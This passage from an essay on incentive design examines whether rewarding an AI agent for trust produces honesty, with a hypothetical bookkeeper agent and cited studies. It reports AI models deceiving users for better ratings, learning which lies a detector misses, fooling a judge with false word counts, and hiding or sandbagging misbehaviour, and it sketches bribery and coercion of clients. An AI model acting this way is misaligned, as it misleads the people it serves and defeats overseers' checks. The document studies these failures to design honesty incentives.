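All of this assumes that the agent ends up pursuing the reward, which training doesn't guarantee. Several goals can produce the same behaviour during training. A bookkeeper with high ratings might value trust, pleased clients or finished reports, or it might simply have a strong habit of telling the truth. AI safety researchers call a trained system a mesa-optimiser if it pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its designers rewarded. Kirchner and von Wendt mention such problems as a source of deception, and a commenter pointed out that rewarding trust doesn't remove them.

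The difference between these goals shows only when they call for different actions. A bookkeeper whose goal is to please clients will go on flattering them even if the designer proves that honesty earns more trust over ten years. One whose goal is to finish reports may use up its clients' trust to do so, as the swindler does. But a bookkeeper that has picked up a habit of honesty may keep it even when a lie would bring more reward, and then it will be more honest than its reward requires.

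Williams and colleagues looked for signs of their models' goals by having them write out private reasoning before answering. When a model encouraged gullible users to do harmful things, its reasoning nearly always justified this as good for the user, even if that meant misreading the user's situation. Such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behavior, so it doesn't establish what goal the model had learned. Still, the finding means that a designer who reads an agent's private reasoning and finds only concern for the client can't conclude that the agent is honest.

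## Change the reward so that honesty earns more

A designer who can't infer an agent's goals from its reasoning can still change what it earns by lying. The designer can adjust each quantity in the earlier comparison: the gain from a lie (D − H), the drop after exposure (H − R), the exposure probability q and the discount factor δ. These changes usually have drawbacks.

### A longer horizon

Raising δ makes the agent give more weight to lies that are exposed late. With the earlier figures, raising the monthly δ from 0.99 to 0.999 means that honesty earns more once the probability of exposure exceeds 0.03 per cent, rather than 0.34 per cent. The designer has to lengthen the training episodes to match.

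Kirchner and von Wendt worry about an agent that imprisons everyone for the sake of later generations, and this risk limits how far δ can safely rise. Suppose the agent would lose all trust for 30 years under such a plan, then gain a permanent increase. At δ = 0.99, everything after the thirtieth year carries only 2.7 per cent of the total weight, so the plan would have to raise later trust about 37-fold to be worthwhile. At δ = 0.999, the later years carry 70 per cent of the weight, and an increase of 43 per cent would be enough. The reward adds up trust over people, so population growth makes the later years count for more. Growth of 0.1 per cent a month would almost cancel the discounting at δ = 0.999.

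For the bookkeeper, a δ of about 0.99 looks like a reasonable compromise. It deters everyday lies that have at least a 1 in 300 chance of exposure each month, while giving the agent little reason to care about the next century. But even a longer horizon wouldn't deter a lie that nobody will ever discover.

### Ratings that wait for the outcome

Delayed ratings lower D, because clients rate the agent only after seeing how its advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping chatbots. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers trained one version on ratings from the end of the conversation and another on ratings from a judge that first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. Language models played the customers and judges during training. The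 chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products lacked, and satisfaction rose while the customers' real benefit fell.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
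| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If we treat the first chatbot as a liar and the second as an honest agent, D is 0.05 points higher than H on immediate ratings but 1.06 points lower on delayed ones. Delayed ratings can therefore make honesty earn more even for an agent that considers only its next rating.

They can't work if the person rating never learns the outcome. In this experiment, people who didn't buy a product learned nothing more about it, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would have kept its rating, much like the model that learned to talk travellers out of their trips.

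Simulated outcomes save the designer from waiting for real ones, and they needn't be perfect. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no reason to lie as long as the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot said. They also admit that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many stages, as those of most business advice do.

### Random audits and penalties

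Audits raise q, and a penalty adds to the cost of exposure. Suppose an auditor checks a random 2 per cent of the bookkeeper's reports and recognises every lie in them, and that nothing else would expose a lie. A lie that gains 0.10 is then worth telling unless the penalty P satisfies

0.02 × P > 0.10,

so P has to be above 5. This is a little over seven months of honest trust, and the designer could collect it by taking back the last eight months' reward. If the auditor recognised only half the lies, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

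If the results were published, the loss of trust would replace some or all of the penalty. At δ = 0.95, that loss is worth 5.7, which is enough without a penalty. At δ = 0.90, it is worth only 2.7, so the designer has to add a penalty of at least 2.3.

The penalty also has to deter the most tempting lie. In the earlier example with δ = 0.95, the bookkeeper saved about 0.93 by hiding a serious error instead of admitting it, even with a 20 per cent chance that someone would find out. To deter this with 2 per cent audits, the designer would need a further penalty of about 0.93/0.02 ≈ 47, or more than five years of honest trust. A new bookkeeper hasn't earned that much, so the designer would have to make its reward negative. The penalty might also be too rare to affect training.

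Auditing serious matters more often makes more sense. At a 20 per cent audit rate, the required penalty falls to about 4.7. The designer could also raise H by refunding part of the reward that the bookkeeper loses when it reports its own error. A refund of half would reduce that loss from 2.07 to about 1.03. The bookkeeper loses 1.14 on average by hiding the error, so it would do better to admit it even without audits.

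An automatic lie detector could check every report, but an agent may learn to get past it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a detector that reads a language model's internal activity, and used it to help label training examples. The labels gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so a lie picked at random earns less on average than the truth if the detector catches more than a third of lies. But when the model learned by trying out its own answers, it found the kinds of lies that the detector missed. With detectors that caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, more than 85 per cent of the model's answers were deceptive.

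Training only on ready-made pairs of answers kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates, probably because the model had less chance to explore. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90 per cent of lies, and a strong penalty for drifting from a model already known to be honest. Even with a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, one model's answers were lies 8 per cent of the time.

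An agent can't avoid a random audit by changing what its reports look like, but it can still learn which lies the auditor doesn't recognise.

### Several indicators of trust

Surveys are easy to game. The bookkeeper could bribe clients by offering a free month for a five-star rating. If it runs their payroll, it could coerce them by hinting that wages might arrive late at firms that complain. It could also manipulate the result by sending each client the survey only on days when their tax refund arrives.

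Kirchner and von Wendt suggest combining surveys with data on behaviour, such as how often people use the agent and whether they follow its advice. They would also count only the trust of clear-minded adults who are free from drugs and psychological pressure. The behavioural data should help against bribery, since a client who sells a five-star rating doesn't necessarily delegate more work. It helps less against coercion, because clients who are afraid to leave keep using the service. Flattery may raise every indicator at once, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with sycophantic AI.

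Adding an indicator can weaken the incentive to be honest. In Levine and Schweitzer's last experiment, an honest record scored 20 points higher on reliance than a record of kind lies, but 17 points lower on money passed. An agent rewarded for the average of the two would gain only 1.5 points from honesty. Rewarding only the lower of the two scores would raise that gain to just 3 points. Choosing indicators that fall when the agent lies therefore matters more than having many of them.

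### Pay only for trust that the agent deserves

A reward for warranted trust pays the agent only when people's reliance matches its reliability. For delegated tasks, the designer can do this by making the fee depend on the result, which it didn't in *The Confidence Game*. With the same tasks as in that game, suppose the designer pays the agent 1 for each delegated success and charges it 1.5 for each delegated failure. The agent then expects:

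- from an easy task: 0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5 ≈ 0.63
- from a hard task: 0.15 − 0.85 × 1.5 ≈ −1.13

Bluffing on a hard task now loses the agent money. The agent and the user both break even when the chance of success is exactly 60 per cent. The right charge for a failure depends on how sure of success the user needs to be. A user who needs to be 90 per cent sure would have to charge 9.

Rewarding only the match between people's trust in an agent and its reliability would be a mistake. A useless bookkeeper whom everybody rightly ignores would score perfectly, and it is easier to become useless than reliable.

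For forecasts, a designer can use a proper scoring rule, which is a payment formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its true belief. One example is the Brier score, where the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't". Suppose the bookkeeper believes that a client's grant application has a 70 per cent chance of success:

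| Reported chance | Penalty if it succeeds | Penalty if it fails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Telling the truth has the lowest expected penalty, and a misstatement adds the square of its size to that penalty. For instance, exaggerating by 20 percentage points adds 0.2² = 0.04.

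This works only if the agent gains nothing else from its forecast, but an agent rewarded for trust also gains when people act on what it says. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* analyses this problem. Suppose the client wants to approve only projects with at least a 60 per cent chance of success, and each approval is worth 0.04 to the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper will exaggerate by up to 20 points to get a project approved. If the client approves everything reported at 60 per cent or more, projects with a 40 per cent chance will be approved. If the client raises the threshold to 80 per cent, the bookkeeper will report 80 or more only for projects with a true chance of at least 60 per cent, which are exactly the ones the client wants to approve.

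The client's decisions are now perfect, but the bookkeeper still reports 80 per cent for every project between 60 and 80. To get truthful reports as well, the designer has to charge the agent exactly what approval is worth to it. The agent then gains nothing from approval, so the designer has in effect removed the reward for being trusted.

### Forecasts that change what people see

Scoring rules also fail when a forecast affects which outcomes anyone observes. Suppose the client hires whichever of two suppliers the bookkeeper rates higher. Supplier A delivers on time 60 per cent of the time, and supplier B only 5 per cent. If the bookkeeper reports these rates, the client hires A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the bookkeeper instead claims that A is never on time, the client hires B, which is usually late, as predicted. The expected penalty is then only about 0.05,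 and nobody finds out that A was better. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes the general problem that the client makes only one decision and so sees the result of only one forecast.

A forecast can also change the outcome. If the bookkeeper warns of a cash shortage, the client may cut spending and avoid it, and the honest warning will look wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests asking for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a shortage if the client keeps spending and the chance if it doesn't. The paper proves that ordinary scoring rules still don't guarantee truthful answers. Under some conditions, a designer can get them by rewarding the agent for how well the client does and adding a suitably scaled accuracy score.

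Competition is another possible remedy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) analyses zero-sum contests between forecasters, in which one gains only what another loses, and shows that neither forecaster then benefits from steering the client's choice. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive for manipulation in a model with audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that rules for yes-or-no forecasts can bring the best report as close to the truth as the designer likes, provided the forecast has only limited influence. It also proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

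All these remedies reward accurate forecasts or good results. They may well produce an honest agent, but it would no longer be rewarded for trust.

### Rewarding honesty directly

A designer can raise H by rewarding honest statements, but the size of the reward matters. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained small language models to say whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" earned b and was never checked, so a model could safely bluff by calling a buggy program correct. The answer "buggy" earned r only if the model gave an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, honesty about a buggy program should earn more than bluffing when p × r is greater than b. No run above that threshold ended in general bluffing, on this task or on similar ones with logic puzzles and school maths.

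Too large a reward caused a different problem. At three times the threshold, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A bookkeeper paid too much for reporting errors might likewise start to report them in correct accounts.

The order of the rewards also mattered. In the logic puzzles, the researchers trained one model with a high reward at first and then cut it to just below the threshold, and the model stayed at least 67 per cent honest. When they used the lower reward from the start, the same model's honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and was still no higher than 47 per cent at the end. High early rewards might help an agent get past the local optimum of flattery.

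OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from everything else. After answering, the model writes a confession listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession can't lower the reward for the answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it hid more than a fifth of its misbehaviour.

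In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it by writing false word counts beside its sentences. Yet its confessions to the same judge became more accurate, until it admitted almost every failure. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, think this is because showing how you cheated is easier than defending a lie. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the judge earns more by cheating. But after cheating, the model earns more by confessing if an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time.

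Their reasoning is plausible for blatant cheating but weaker for subtle faults. Suppose the judge would notice an omission 1 per cent of the time but would misunderstand an honest explanation 5 per cent of the time. The model would then get more reward by admitting a few small faults and leaving out the subtle one. Barak and colleagues found that further training made models admit misbehaviour more clearly on most tests, but it seemed to make them worse at this on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because they admitted that their answers were wrong but didn't say why they had given them.

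Later work gives more reasons for caution. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), confession rates varied greatly with the hidden behaviour and with the question asked. One model with no implanted misbehaviour made up a specific and sinister confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the main model answers, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour.

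This separation also means that a confession by itself doesn't make the agent more honest with clients. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. If the designer passed confessions on to clients, q would rise, but a trust-rewarded agent would then lose reward by confessing, so it would have a reason to stop. Training the main answers for honesty avoids this problem. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports the only available result, a modest drop in the deception rate from 51 to 40 per cent after fine-tuning towards honesty.

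### Whether a trust reward avoids defining honesty

A designer could instead make honesty a constraint and tell the agent to maximise trust without ever lying. If the constraint held, D would no longer matter, even for lies that nobody could expose. But training can enforce a constraint only by penalising the violations that someone detects, so the constraint still depends on q. The lie detector experiments show how an agent might learn to lie without triggering the detector.

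A defender of the plain trust reward could reply that it at least avoids the need to define honesty, because people withdraw their trust when they feel deceived. This reply has some merit. If John finds out about Mary's date, he doesn't need a theory of misleading truths to trust her less. The people in the shopping experiment also didn't need a definition of honesty to give a lower rating to a chatbot that had sold them the wrong television.

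But the reply assumes that people notice the deception, and many of the people the sycophantic AI flattered called it honest. The designer also has to define trust in a way that excludes bribed, coerced and manipulated answers. Deciding whether a well-timed survey or a comforting half-truth counts as manipulation takes much the same judgement as defining honesty. So a trust reward postpones most of the problem of defining honesty and leaves some of it to clients, who may judge badly.

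A narrow definition of deception may be enough to start with. Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation. A similar rule could forbid the bookkeeper from saying anything that its own records contradict. This would rule out the claim to have checked 400 invoices, but would allow the bookkeeper to say that no client has ever complained about its returns, even if it filed its first one yesterday. Delayed ratings could discourage such half-truths, at least when the client later learns how new the bookkeeper was.
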